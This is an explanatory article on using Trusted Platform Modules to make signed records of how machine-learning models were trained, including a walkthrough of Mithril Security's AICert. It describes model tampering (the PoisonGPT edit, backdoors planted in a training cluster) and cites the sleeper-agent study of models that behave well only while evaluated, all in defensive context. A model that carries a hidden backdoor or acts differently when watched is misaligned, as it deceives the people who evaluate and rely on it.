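# Recording Machine-Learning Training with Trusted Platform Modules and Hardware Attestation

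## Why is it hard to show how a model was trained?

People who use an AI model usually have to rely on its developer's account of how it was trained, and the obvious ways of checking that account work badly or are expensive. A training record is meant to address this problem. It is a signed statement that ties the inputs of one training run (its code, its data and the model it started from) to the model it produced. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that most servers already contain, can help make such a record hard to forge.

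### What training produces

A neural network applies a long sequence of arithmetic operations to an input, and its weights are the numbers those operations use, often billions of them. Training starts with random weights. In each step, a program feeds the network a small batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this step many thousands of times and occasionally saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The model that people download is normally one of the last checkpoints.

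Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a very large dataset. Fine-tuning starts from a finished checkpoint and continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It either changes all the weights or, with less computation, keeps them fixed and trains a small add-on. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that only a few organisations pretrain models, so others start from checkpoints that somebody else made.

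### Three claims about a file

A released model is one or a few files, so standard cryptographic tools apply to it as they do to any other file. One such tool is a hash, or digest, which is a short fixed-length value computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes can therefore show that two files are identical, but not that they are similar.

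A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a file (in practice, its hash) with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since.

Suppose now that one party, the prover, makes a claim about a model, and another party, the verifier, wants to check it. The prover might be a company that sells the model, the verifier a customer or a regulator. The prover could be claiming any of these:

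- This file is unaltered.
- This party published it.
- This process produced it.

An ordinary signature supports the claims that a model is unaltered and that it came from a particular publisher, if the verifier has the publisher's genuine public key. It doesn't show how the model was trained. A company can sign a model trained on pirated books as easily as one trained on licensed books, and both signatures will be valid. A training record has to support the claim about how the model was trained.

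*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that the EU's AI Act requires detailed documentation of models but relies on providers to be truthful. The paper also raises the concern that providers may train a model on the same tests that a safety institute will use. One proposed remedy is an AI bill of materials, a document listing the data, code, base model and settings used to make a model. Software has had such lists for some time, but according to the paper, nobody can check the AI version by rebuilding the model from it.

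### Why publishing everything does not settle it

In *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, Huynh and Hardouin use two characters, Alice and Bob, to explain the problem. Alice gives Bob a model M, code C and dataset D, and says she produced M by running C on D. If Bob runs C on D and gets exactly M, he has excellent grounds to believe her, because different code or data would almost never produce the same billions of numbers that make up M.

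Programmers already check ordinary software this way. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. If an intruder has tampered with the official build server, an outsider can recompile the program and see that the hashes differ.

But Bob will usually not get M, partly because training deliberately uses random initial weights and a random order of examples. According to *SciCheck* (2026), two runs of the same procedure from different random starts reach different but equally valid weights. Bob therefore has no single correct answer to recompute. Alice can remove this obstacle by publishing her seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, but rounding can still make Bob's weights differ from hers.

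Computers store weights to limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, in arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most training, split long sums among thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some machine instructions round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same published seed also produces different random numbers on different makes of chip, because each make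 has its own generator.

These discrepancies start in the last digits but can grow. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen point, made two copies, changed one slightly, and trained both to the end with identical randomness. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions, but this effect faded quickly as training went on. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Two fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint will therefore often end up near each other. This is of limited help to Bob because even nearly identical weights have entirely different hashes.

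*Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) measured how much results varied when image classifiers were trained repeatedly on GPUs with the same initial weights and order of examples. Accuracy on test images had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.027 when the random seeds also varied. The software is several generations old, so the exact ratio may not carry over to current systems.

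*Hawkeye* (2026) warns that even a correct rerun may not match the original bit for bit, so a mismatch is not evidence of cheating. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an intruder who breaks into a legitimate training cluster and plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. A rerun on clean machines produces different weights. Because a rerun of an honest job would also have produced different weights, the verifier cannot tell from the mismatch whether anyone tampered with the training.

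Hatta reports that the Software Engineering Institute in the US considers the problem of irreproducibility overstated, because careful control of seeds and parallel execution reduces it to a set of well-understood engineering tasks. Hatta also cites a team that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. This view seems right for a single type of machine, and the common training frameworks have a deterministic mode for repeating results. But according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), settings that make results repeatable on one GPU design do not make them match across different designs, such as Nvidia's H100 and its older V100. To reproduce Alice's results, Bob would need her hardware and software, or something very close to them.

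Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn have since removed that restriction. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, using operations rewritten to round in the same way and in the same order on every supported chip. An outsider can replay any one of the run's roughly 81,000 steps on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple GPU and get the same bits. On the full cluster of 48 GPUs, their software processed about a fifth as much text per second as well-optimised standard software. Partly because of this slowdown, they trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores worse on benchmarks.

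Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go too far in calling training "inherently non-reproducible", as do Huynh and Hardouin in calling claims about a model's origin unfalsifiable, but both descriptions are fair for nearly every model in use. The builder has to choose reproducibility before the run begins and accept the overhead at every step. Donaghy and colleagues present their language model as the first whose builders did so throughout. Current standards of openness do not require reproducibility. Hatta notes that the Open Source AI Definition requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, which would have a different hash from the original.

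### What a rerun costs

Even if training were exactly reproducible, repeating a run to check it would be expensive. The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with all their data, code and checkpoints, which is about as much as a verifier could ask of a prover. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, at a cost of $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. For the final runs of the whole Olmo 3 family, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives a total of about 1.49 million GPU-hours and 1,947 megawatt-hours of electricity.

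Commercial models cost far more to train. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs of its released models, only a tenth of its spending on research computing. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive single runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The expense currently falls on whoever doubts a claim about how a model was trained. Liu and Sharma (2026) observe in *Training Witnesses* that the reader of a research paper must repeat the training to check it.

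Fine-tuning usually takes less time than pretraining. Everything Ettinger and colleagues did to Olmo 3 after pretraining, including repeated trials with different settings, took about nine of the 56 days, and many fine-tuning jobs are tiny by comparison. A rerun requires the training data, so for these small jobs the larger obstacle may be secrecy. A prover may be unable to share the data because it contains personal information or other people's copyrighted work, or unwilling because it is the most valuable thing the company owns.

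### PoisonGPT and the limits of inspection

A verifier who cannot repeat the training can examine the trained model instead, but only by running and testing it. A competent reader can to some extent infer what ordinary software does from its text, but nobody can do this with a list of several billion numbers. A stunt in 2023 showed how little a test can reveal.

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how the startup Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. Mithril used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a published method that rewrites a single factual association directly in a model's weights, to make the model say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon. The edited model answered other questions as before. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the name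 "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real one. The page said that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database, but it did not mention that the model had been tampered with. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril made the matter public.

Huynh and Hardouin ran both the original and the edited model through ToxiGen, a standard benchmark, and found a 0.1% difference in accuracy. They conclude that standard benchmarks do not detect the edit, but their evidence for this is weak. ToxiGen is the only benchmark for which they give a result, and because it concerns toxic language, it was unlikely to expose a false claim about the moon. The demonstration does support a narrower conclusion that is still troubling. An edit to one fact can leave a general score almost unchanged, and a tester who does not know which fact to ask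 about is unlikely to find the edit. It is easy to imagine more harmful changes to a model. Aguirre and Millet cite Anthropic's "sleeper agent" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to behave well during evaluation and badly afterwards.

PoisonGPT involved both impersonating EleutherAI and editing its model, and an ordinary signature protects only against the impersonation. Mithril had none of EleutherAI's keys, so a user who insisted on EleutherAI's signature would have rejected the file. Huynh and Hardouin also say that the impersonation is not difficult to defend against. The edit is harder to defend against, because if someone inside EleutherAI had made it before publication, the signature would have been genuine and the model would still have output the false claim that Gagarin landed on the moon.

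### Recording the run while it happens

A verifier who can neither repeat the training cheaply nor work out its history from the weights needs something trustworthy present during the run. Huynh and Hardouin compare this to US government inspectors watching sausages being made, because a consumer cannot learn much from the finished sausage. Hardware can do the inspector's job. Millet's *AICert v1.0* introduces the tool Mithril made in response to PoisonGPT, AICert, which uses a TPM to record fine-tuning runs. Other researchers use only software and spot-check a run by repeating short stretches between checkpoints.

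Hardware can protect a training job or help record it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed so that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter it. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, like those that cloud companies rent out. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are technologies that protect such machines. A TPM stores hashes of the software and data that a machine reports to it, and it signs reports of those hashes with keys that software cannot read. It does not shield the training job itself.

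## How does a TPM record and sign what a machine has loaded?

A TPM responds to commands from the machine it sits in, and it cannot inspect that machine's memory, disks or graphics processors. Two commands matter most for a training record. One adds a measurement, which is the hash of a piece of software or data, to a running summary inside the TPM. The other signs that summary. A verifier can then check the signature and work out which measurements went into the summary, but must still trust that the software sent accurate measurements.

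The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, maintains the TPM standard and describes its architecture in *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019). The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists Version 185, from March 2026, as the latest revision.

### From the first code to the operating system

When a computer starts, its processor first runs a small piece of firmware that the manufacturer has put at a fixed location. This code hashes the next piece of firmware, sends the hash to the TPM, and only then hands over control. The next piece does the same for whatever follows it, and this process, called measured boot, continues through the boot loader to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

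Measured boot records a program's hash in the TPM before the program's first instruction runs. If programs measured themselves after starting, a malicious one could send the hash of a harmless one. Measured boot does not stop a malicious program from running. The Trusted Computing Group designed the process so that a machine may load anything, including insecure software, as long as it accurately reports what it loaded.

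No earlier code can measure the first code a machine runs, so the first code sends the TPM a value representing its own identity. A malicious version could send the genuine version's value. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) therefore describes the first code as implicitly trusted, and in practice a verifier trusts the machine's manufacturer. This trust may need to extend beyond the first few instructions. *Measured Boot*, part of the documentation for the open-source firmware project coreboot, explains that the firmware usually takes its earliest measurements before the TPM is ready. It keeps them in a log and sends them to the TPM later, so code that runs in between could in principle alter them.

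### The extend rule

The TPM keeps its summary in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software can't write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only extend the PCR, which means that the TPM replaces the old value using this rule:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The register stays the same size no matter how many measurements software adds.

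A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Suppose a register starts at 0 and the TPM uses the insecure rule new = (31·old + 17·m + 5) mod 1000, where m is the measurement and "mod 1000" means keeping the last three digits. Measuring 4 and then 9 gives:

- (31·0 + 17·4 + 5) mod 1000 = 73
- (31·73 + 17·9 + 5) mod 1000 = 421

Measuring 9 and then 4 gives:

- (31·0 + 17·9 + 5) mod 1000 = 158
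- (31·158 + 17·4 + 5) mod 1000 = 971

The final value therefore depends on the order of the measurements as well as on the measurements themselves.

The toy rule is easy to defeat. Suppose malware with measurement 9 loaded first, so the register holds 158. The malware can solve a simple equation to find that extending the register with 854 produces 421, the value from the honest boot. With a real cryptographic hash, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a measurement. Guessing is also infeasible, because SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, while the toy rule has a thousand. Software can add measurements to a PCR, but it cannot remove one or return the register to a chosen value.

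A TPM has many PCRs, and by convention PCs use them for different things. The table combines the lists in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* and TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which is part of the documentation for a widely used firmware codebase.

| PCR | Usual contents on a PC |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Main firmware and platform configuration |
| 2–3 | Additional firmware drivers and their configuration |
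| 4–5 | Boot loader, its configuration and the disk's partition table |
| 6 | Manufacturer-specific measurements |
| 7 | Rules about whose signed boot software may run |
| 8–15 | Operating system |
| 16 | Debugging |
| 17–22 | A chain of measurements started without a reboot |
| 23 | Applications |

### The event log and its replay

A verifier can't tell from a PCR value such as 421 what the machine loaded. But if the machine should load exactly the same things every time, the verifier can compute the expected value in advance and compare it with the reported one. Clients of BlindLlama, an AI server from Mithril Security, check its firmware registers this way, according to BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*. The method is rigid because any legitimate update changes the expected value.

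For anything more variable, the machine keeps an event log, which lists every measurement in order and the PCR it went into. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) describes the boot log as covering hashes of firmware and software, configuration settings and other important boot events. The log is kept in ordinary storage, where an intruder could edit it, so the verifier has to check it. The verifier starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend rule to each entry in turn, and compares the result with the value the TPM signed.

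In the toy example, a log that lists 4 and then 9 replays to 421. If someone deletes the 9, the log replays to 73, and if someone swaps the entries, it replays to 971. Neither value matches 421, so the verifier rejects the altered log.

A matching log is complete and in the right order, but the software it lists may still be bad. For example, a boot loader with a well-known security hole still produces a matching log. The verifier therefore also has to compare the entries with a list of acceptable hashes, which TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021) calls a reference manifest. The verifier should identify each program by its hash rather than by the name beside it, because the name may never have entered the register.

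A mismatch is harder to interpret. The firmware project Dasharo warns that boot loaders add their own measurements after the firmware has finished, so failing to reconstruct a PCR does not necessarily mean the firmware is faulty. A verifier who gets a mismatch should reject the record but should not conclude that somebody tampered with the machine.

### What a quote contains

When software wants a signed report, it asks the TPM for a quote. It chooses which PCRs to include and supplies a short piece of data of its own. The TPM puts together a structure and signs it. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the structure includes:

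- a fixed marker showing that the TPM generated it
- the data that the caller supplied
- the TPM's clock and its counts of resets and restarts
- the TPM's firmware version
- the list of chosen PCRs and one hash computed over all their values.

A TPM 2.0 quote contains a signed hash of the PCR values. The prover sends the values separately, and the verifier hashes them and compares the result with the signed hash. Software can extend a PCR after the quote but before the prover reads the values, which would make an honest machine fail the check. The specification suggests reading the PCRs before and after the quote, or repeating the quote until the values agree.

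The marker helps prevent a simple forgery. A TPM can sign outside data as well as quotes, so a prover could write a fake quote and have a genuine TPM sign it. To block this, the attestation key, which signs quotes, is restricted to signing hashes that the TPM has computed itself. If the TPM finds the marker at the start of outside data while hashing it, it will not sign the hash with that key. A TPM can also sign quotes with an unrestricted key, but according to the specification, holders of such keys can forge quotes. The verifier therefore has to check both the marker and the type of key.

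### Freshness and restarts

A prover could save a quote from a day when the machine was clean and present it after installing something else. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number, and the prover passes it to the TPM as the caller's data. The TPM copies it into the quote without interpreting it. A quote containing the right nonce must have been made after the verifier chose that nonce.

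A quote made today can cover a PCR that software last extended months ago, so a fresh signature does not mean the measurements are recent. This is usually acceptable for a published training record, because the record concerns a past event and later readers cannot all send nonces during the run. They instead need to know whether the recorded inputs and the final weights belong to the same uninterrupted session.

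The reset and restart counters help a verifier detect whether a machine rebooted between two quotes. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a machine that produces a good quote, switches to untrusted software, carries out a transaction, reboots, and produces another good quote. Without a counter, nothing in the two quotes would reveal what happened in between. The reset counter goes up whenever the TPM starts afresh and loses its previous state. The restart counter goes up after events such as waking from sleep. If both counters are the same in quotes from the beginning and end of a training run, the machine did not reboot in between. To protect privacy, the TPM normally adds a secret constant to each counter, so the verifier can see the change in a counter but not its true value. The constant differs between attestation keys, so the same key should sign both quotes.

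A reboot returns the PCRs to their initial values. If an attacker could reset the TPM without resetting the host, malicious software could clear the PCRs and replay the measurements of a clean boot. The Trusted Computing Group therefore requires PC manufacturers to make sure the TPM resets whenever the host does and at no other time.

Between reboots, ordinary software on a PC can reset PCRs 16 and 23 but not PCRs 0 to 15. This makes PCR 23 risky for a training record, because a program could record one dataset, reset the register, and record a different dataset. The final quote would then reflect only the later one. The verifier can rule this out only by knowing that no software on the machine would do it.

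PCRs 17 to 22 are for machines whose processors can start a new chain of measurements without a reboot. The processor protects a region of memory, measures the code there and sends the measurement to the TPM through a dedicated hardware channel. The TPM sets PCR 17 to zero and extends it with the measurement. Since PCR 17 can hold all ones after an ordinary reboot, a value that replays from zero is evidence that the processor started a new chain. The new chain excludes the boot firmware, but the verifier has to trust the processor's maker for the first step.

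### Linking the signing key to a genuine TPM

Anyone can sign a fake quote with a key created in ordinary software, so the verifier needs evidence that the attestation key is in a real TPM. This evidence comes from the endorsement key, which identifies the TPM and normally has a certificate from the manufacturer.

The attestation key and the endorsement key are separate, though some guides wrongly say that the first is derived from the second. A TPM may generate both from the same internal secret, but it does not compute one from the other. The endorsement key usually can't sign quotes, because it is a decryption key. Using it with every verifier would also let verifiers combine their records and track the machine.

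Instead, a certifier checks that both keys are in the same TPM. The certifier can be the verifier or a separate authority that the verifier trusts. The Trusted Computing Group specifies a procedure that works like this:

1. The TPM creates an attestation key. The prover sends the certifier its public half and a list of its properties, together with the certificate for the endorsement key.
2. The certifier checks the certificate. It also checks that the attestation key has the signing restriction and cannot leave the TPM that made it.
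3. The certifier chooses a random secret and encrypts it. The encryption key is, in simplified form, KDF(seed, name). KDF is a function for deriving keys, the seed is a random value that only the private endorsement key can recover, and the name is a hash of the attestation key's public half and properties.
4. The TPM uses its endorsement key to recover the seed. It releases the secret only if a key with exactly that name is loaded.
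5. The prover returns the secret, and the certifier issues a certificate for the attestation key.

A prover might try to get a key made in ordinary software certified. If the prover describes the key as unable to leave its TPM, a genuine TPM will not load it, because the TPM gives that property only to keys it generated itself. If the prover describes the key honestly, the certifier will reject it. The procedure works only if the certifier has good reason to trust the endorsement key's certificate.

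A cloud provider can skip the procedure and certify the attestation keys of its own TPMs directly. BlindLlama relied on such certificates, but its documentation warned that Microsoft Azure did not yet provide a signed endorsement for the attestation key. Without that endorsement, a client can verify a quote's signature but has no cryptographic evidence that a TPM made it.

### From recording the boot to recording data

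Measured boot normally ends once the operating system is running, before anyone opens a training script or dataset. A training record has to continue the chain of measurements from there.

Linux can do this with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) traces IMA to a design that Reiner Sailer and three colleagues published in 2004. The kernel hashes a file when a program runs or opens it, before the program gets access to the contents. It then logs the hash and extends it into a PCR, normally PCR 10. The boot loader has already measured the kernel by then, so a verifier can tell which kernel took the later measurements and decide whether to trust it.

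The machine's administrator sets a policy for which files IMA measures. A common policy covers programs, software libraries and files that the administrator's account opens. A policy for training could also cover datasets and base models. Programs rarely open files in the same order twice, so PCR 10 has no single correct value that a verifier could compute in advance. The verifier has to replay the log and look at the individual entries.

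The training software can also take the measurements itself. It could measure its code, settings, dataset and base model before the run, and the finished weights afterwards. BlindLlama does something similar for a model already in use. Its server extends PCRs with hashes of its own code, the model's weights, and the certificate that identifies the server on an encrypted connection. This lets a client check that it is connected to a server with the expected code and weights.

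The main processor hashes large files and sends the TPM only the short result, so file size is not a problem for the TPM. The TPM can hash data itself, but each command handles at most 1,024 bytes, and many TPMs are chips on slow connections. Hashing a large dataset this way would take a very long time and have little benefit, because software would still choose which bytes to send.

### The TPM does not observe training

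The TPM signs a summary of the measurements that software sends to it. It does not observe training itself, so the record is only as reliable as the measured software that sent those measurements.

A script could hash a licensed dataset, extend the hash into a PCR, and then train on pirated books. The TPM would still sign the resulting PCR value, and the signature, nonce and log would all pass their checks, because the script did send that hash.

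If the operating system measured the script before running it, the script's hash is in the log, and a verifier who has the source code can check whether the script hashes the same data that it feeds to the model. This check depends on the order of measurements. Each program's hash enters a PCR before the program can send measurements of its own, so the verifier can inspect the programs one after another, back to the first code that the manufacturer supplied.

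This works only if the measured software also keeps other people and programs from using the TPM. An administrator who can log in to an ordinary server can extend a PCR with any hash, including that of a dataset no program on the machine has opened, and the record would then be false even if the training script were flawless. A verifier should therefore examine the whole system, including whether anyone can log in or install software during the run. If an attacker exploits a bug in the measured software, measurements made before the attack remain in the PCR, but the verifier can no longer rely on those made afterward.

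### Two ways to record the result

After training, the record has to include the hash of the finished weights. Software can extend the hash into a PCR or put it in the quote field that normally holds the nonce. In both cases the TPM's signature covers the hash together with the earlier measurements, but only the first method changes the PCR's value.

Once software has extended the result's hash into a PCR that cannot be reset, the hash stays in the history until the next reboot. It comes after the hashes of the inputs, and every later quote that includes the PCR reflects it, so a new verifier can ask for a new quote with a new nonce. If another program adds a second "result", both entries appear in the log. The disadvantage is that a machine that produces thousands of results needs a long log, because each result changes the PCR.

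Putting the hash in the quote leaves the PCRs unchanged and gives each result its own quote. But a program with access to the attestation key could request one quote for the real weights and another for different weights. Both quotes would have valid signatures and the same PCR values, and the prover could show the verifier either one. A TPM's optional audit function, which keeps a running hash of selected commands, could reveal the extra quote, but only if someone turns it on and the verifier checks it. The field that holds the hash must also show that the quote is fresh, so software must combine the result with the nonce, for example by hashing them together.

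A PCR that cannot be reset seems the better choice for a training run, which produces one main result. Putting the hash in the quote makes more sense for a system that produces many small results.

Sokolov tested the quote method on signed records from AI agents, which are models that take actions such as calling other software. Each record, which Sokolov calls an action evidence package, logs an agent's action, who authorised it and its result. The agent's own software writes the record, so a valid signature does not show which model was running.

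The experiment used one workstation and a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated boot extended PCRs 0 to 3, with PCR 3 holding a made-up digest that stood in for the model. The software then combined a hash of the action's outcome with a fresh nonce and had the imitation TPM include this in a quote. A simple checking program handled four cases:

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected PCR values and a fresh nonce | Attested |
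| A different stand-in digest in PCR 3 | Contested: the signature was valid but the PCR values were wrong |
| An old quote presented in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| A false outcome presented with the original quote | Rejected |

The TPM specification predicts these results, so the experiment shows that existing tools can carry out the steps, not that the scheme resists an attacker. Sokolov calls it a feasibility demonstration, "not a hardware-rooted guarantee". It used an imitation TPM and a synthetic agent record, and did not measure an actual model. The checking program did not examine a manufacturer's certificates, and the experiment tested only one way of reaching each verdict. Sokolov also describes the translation of these verdicts into draft internet standards as provisional. On a real PC, the stand-in digest would need a different register because firmware already uses PCR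 3.

Even with a genuine TPM and a properly measured model, the quote would show only that software had the TPM sign a hash of the outcome while the PCRs held certain values. It would not show that the model produced the outcome. Sokolov points out that repeating the computation often cannot determine whether it did, because many models generate text partly at random. The verifier would have to inspect the measured software to see whether it could have submitted an outcome from another source.

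## How has a TPM been used to record a fine-tuning run?

AICert combines these pieces to record a real fine-tuning job. Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, announced it as a proof of concept on July 23, 2024 and released the code under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. Aguirre and Millet explain that they designed AICert to work with GPUs because an existing project, Model Transparency, did not support them at the time. AICert records only fine-tuning and runs only on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

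Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* lists four components. Mithril OS is a ready-made operating system image. A server program inside it carries out the training and produces the record. The prover orders a run with a command-line tool, and the verifier checks the record with a Python library.

### One run from start to finish

The example in the README for Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) fine-tunes TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, on a 2,000-row file from Alpaca, a collection of instructions paired with answers. The prover describes the job in a configuration file for Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program. This file differs from a normal Axolotl file only in that the prover has to pin the base model and the dataset to exact versions, by adding a commit identifier to each name, and give the path of the data file.

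Before the first job, the prover runs a script that builds Mithril OS, uploads it to Azure and saves the PCR values that the image should produce. After that, one command starts each run:

1. The tool creates a virtual machine on Azure, by default one with an Nvidia A100 GPU, and boots Mithril OS on it. The boot process fills the lower PCRs.
2. The server hashes the certificate it will use for encrypted connections and extends the hash into PCR 15.
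3. The tool obtains a quote and compares it with the saved values. If they differ, it closes the connection. If they match, it sends the configuration file.
4. The server downloads the base model and the dataset, hashes them and extends the hashes into PCR 14.
5. The server places the inputs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and Axolotl trains the model there.
6. The server hashes the outputs and extends the hashes into PCR 8.
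7. The server requests a quote covering all the PCRs and returns it with the finished model, in a file that serves as the AI bill of materials.

PCR 15 protects the prover from an impostor who runs a different server and passes on a quote from a genuine AICert machine. The register holds the hash of a certificate, and the impostor cannot complete an encrypted connection under that certificate because they do not have its private key. The register matters less to somebody who checks the record months later.

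Ordinary software cannot reset PCRs 8 and 14, so each run gets a new virtual machine to keep them free of entries from earlier jobs. Inputs and outputs are recorded in separate registers, and the extend rule preserves order only within a register. The verifier therefore cannot tell from the PCR values alone that the server measured the inputs before the outputs, and has to establish this from the server's code.

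The container has no outside connection during training, so Axolotl can use only the model and data that the server has already collected. A firewall also restricts the host machine. Mithril Security describes it as blocking everything except connections within the machine and DNS queries, which look up internet addresses. However, the published rules also allow connections to two Azure service addresses and accept any incoming traffic sent from port 53, the port that DNS servers use. Anyone on the internet can send traffic from port 53, so these rules alone would not stop an outsider from reaching a program that was listening on the host. A reviewer would want this fixed, although it may be harmless in practice because Azure can filter traffic before it arrives and there may be nothing useful to connect to.

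### What the tool checks and what the verifier checks

AICert's verification command checks that the quote comes from a genuine TPM and compares the boot measurements with known values. It also prints the components of the run, including the model, dataset and configuration. But according to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, AICert has no known values for PCRs 8, 14 and 15, so users have to check those hashes themselves.

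| PCR | What it records in AICert | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Firmware | Tool, against saved values |
| 4 | Kernel, the files it starts with and the code that launches it | Tool, against a saved value |
| 12–13 | Changes to the kernel's command line; system extensions | Tool, which requires zeros |
| 15 | The server's certificate | User |
| 14 | Base model, dataset and other inputs | User |
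| 8 | Outputs, including the weights | User |

The tool also checks the identity of four container images, one of which contains Axolotl. Docker, the software that runs the containers, normally identifies an image by a digest, which exists only if the machine downloaded the image from a registry. AICert ships its containers inside the operating system image, so it instead uses Docker's image IDs, which stay the same when a machine loads an image from a saved file.

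Suppose a verifier has downloaded the fine-tuned TinyLlama and its bill of materials. The verifier first hashes the weights and looks for that hash among the listed outputs, then does the same for the base model and the data file. Next, the verifier checks that the listed hashes reproduce the signed PCR values. If the server extended PCR 8 with a single hash m, the register holds H(0 || m), where 0 is its starting value. Comparing the file's hash directly with PCR 8 will therefore show a mismatch even when the record is correct. If the server extended PCR 14 with a model hash a and then a dataset hash b, the register should hold H(H(0 || a) || b).

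The manual comparison between the published weights and PCR 8 is still necessary after the automatic check succeeds, because that check shows only that AICert's software ran on a machine with a genuine TPM. A dishonest prover could fine-tune one model on harmless data, keep the valid bill of materials, and publish it with a completely different model, and only the manual comparison would reveal the swap.

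### Why the image has to be fixed

The tool can compare boot measurements with saved values only because every AICert machine is supposed to boot the same software. Ordinary servers vary too much for this. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a security engineer's account from April 2026, gives the example of a fleet with three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four kernels and three sets of startup files. One hardware model then has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations of PCR values, and no public database lists them. The engineer concludes that exact matching is practical only when one image produces one predictable measurement.

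Mithril OS comes close, though every kernel update requires a new saved value for PCR 4. Mithril Security's product page, *AICert*, describes a service in which provers supply their own training code as a Docker image, but the README's workflow accepts only a configuration file for the copy of Axolotl already in the image. This restriction seems sensible for a first version, because a reviewer can examine the training program once and then read a short configuration file for each job.

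Microsoft supplies the firmware with the virtual machine, so Mithril does not control it. If Microsoft changes the firmware, PCR 0 can change too, and a legitimate run will fail the check until someone vouches for a new value.

The saved values must also come from a source the verifier trusts. Mithril Security describes the base image as fixed and open to public audit. In the README, however, the prover builds the image, and the build script writes the list of expected PCR values. A dishonest prover could build an altered image that records false hashes and give the verifier the matching list, and every automatic check would succeed. The verifier must either get the list from an independent reviewer or rebuild the image. Although the training is not reproducible, the operating system's build must be, or rebuilding does not help.

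PCR 4 measures the kernel and the small set of files that load with it. The server and the containers sit on the disk, so someone could replace the server without changing PCR 4 unless the disk's contents are tied to that measurement. A common way to do this on Linux is to hash the disk in blocks, combine the results into one root hash, and put that hash on the kernel's command line. The kernel then will not read any block that has changed. According to the documentation of systemd, which manages most Linux systems, the boot process measures a command line built into the kernel image. Mithril states that changing the host's firewall rules changes PCR 4, so Mithril OS presumably ties the disk to PCR 4 in this way or an equivalent one, but a reviewer should confirm this.

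### Registers missing from the sample file

The README's sample file of expected values covers PCRs 0 to 4, 12 and 13. It has to leave out PCRs 8, 14 and 15, whose values depend on the job, but it also leaves out 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11. The final quote includes all the PCRs, so a stricter verifier could still examine the omitted ones.

Most of these omissions look defensible. According to UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which lists how Linux software uses each register, PCR 11 covers the components of the kernel image, which PCR 4 should already cover. PCR 9 records startup files, which are largely inside that image too. A verifier who accepts only one exact kernel image doesn't need PCR 7, which records the rules about whose signatures are acceptable. PCR 5 covers the disk's partition table, which matters much less if a root hash already fixes the disk's contents.

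AICert does not use PCR 10, the register for Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture. If it did, the kernel would keep its own list of the data files that programs opened, and a verifier could compare this list with the server's. Without the kernel's list, the record of the inputs depends on the server alone.

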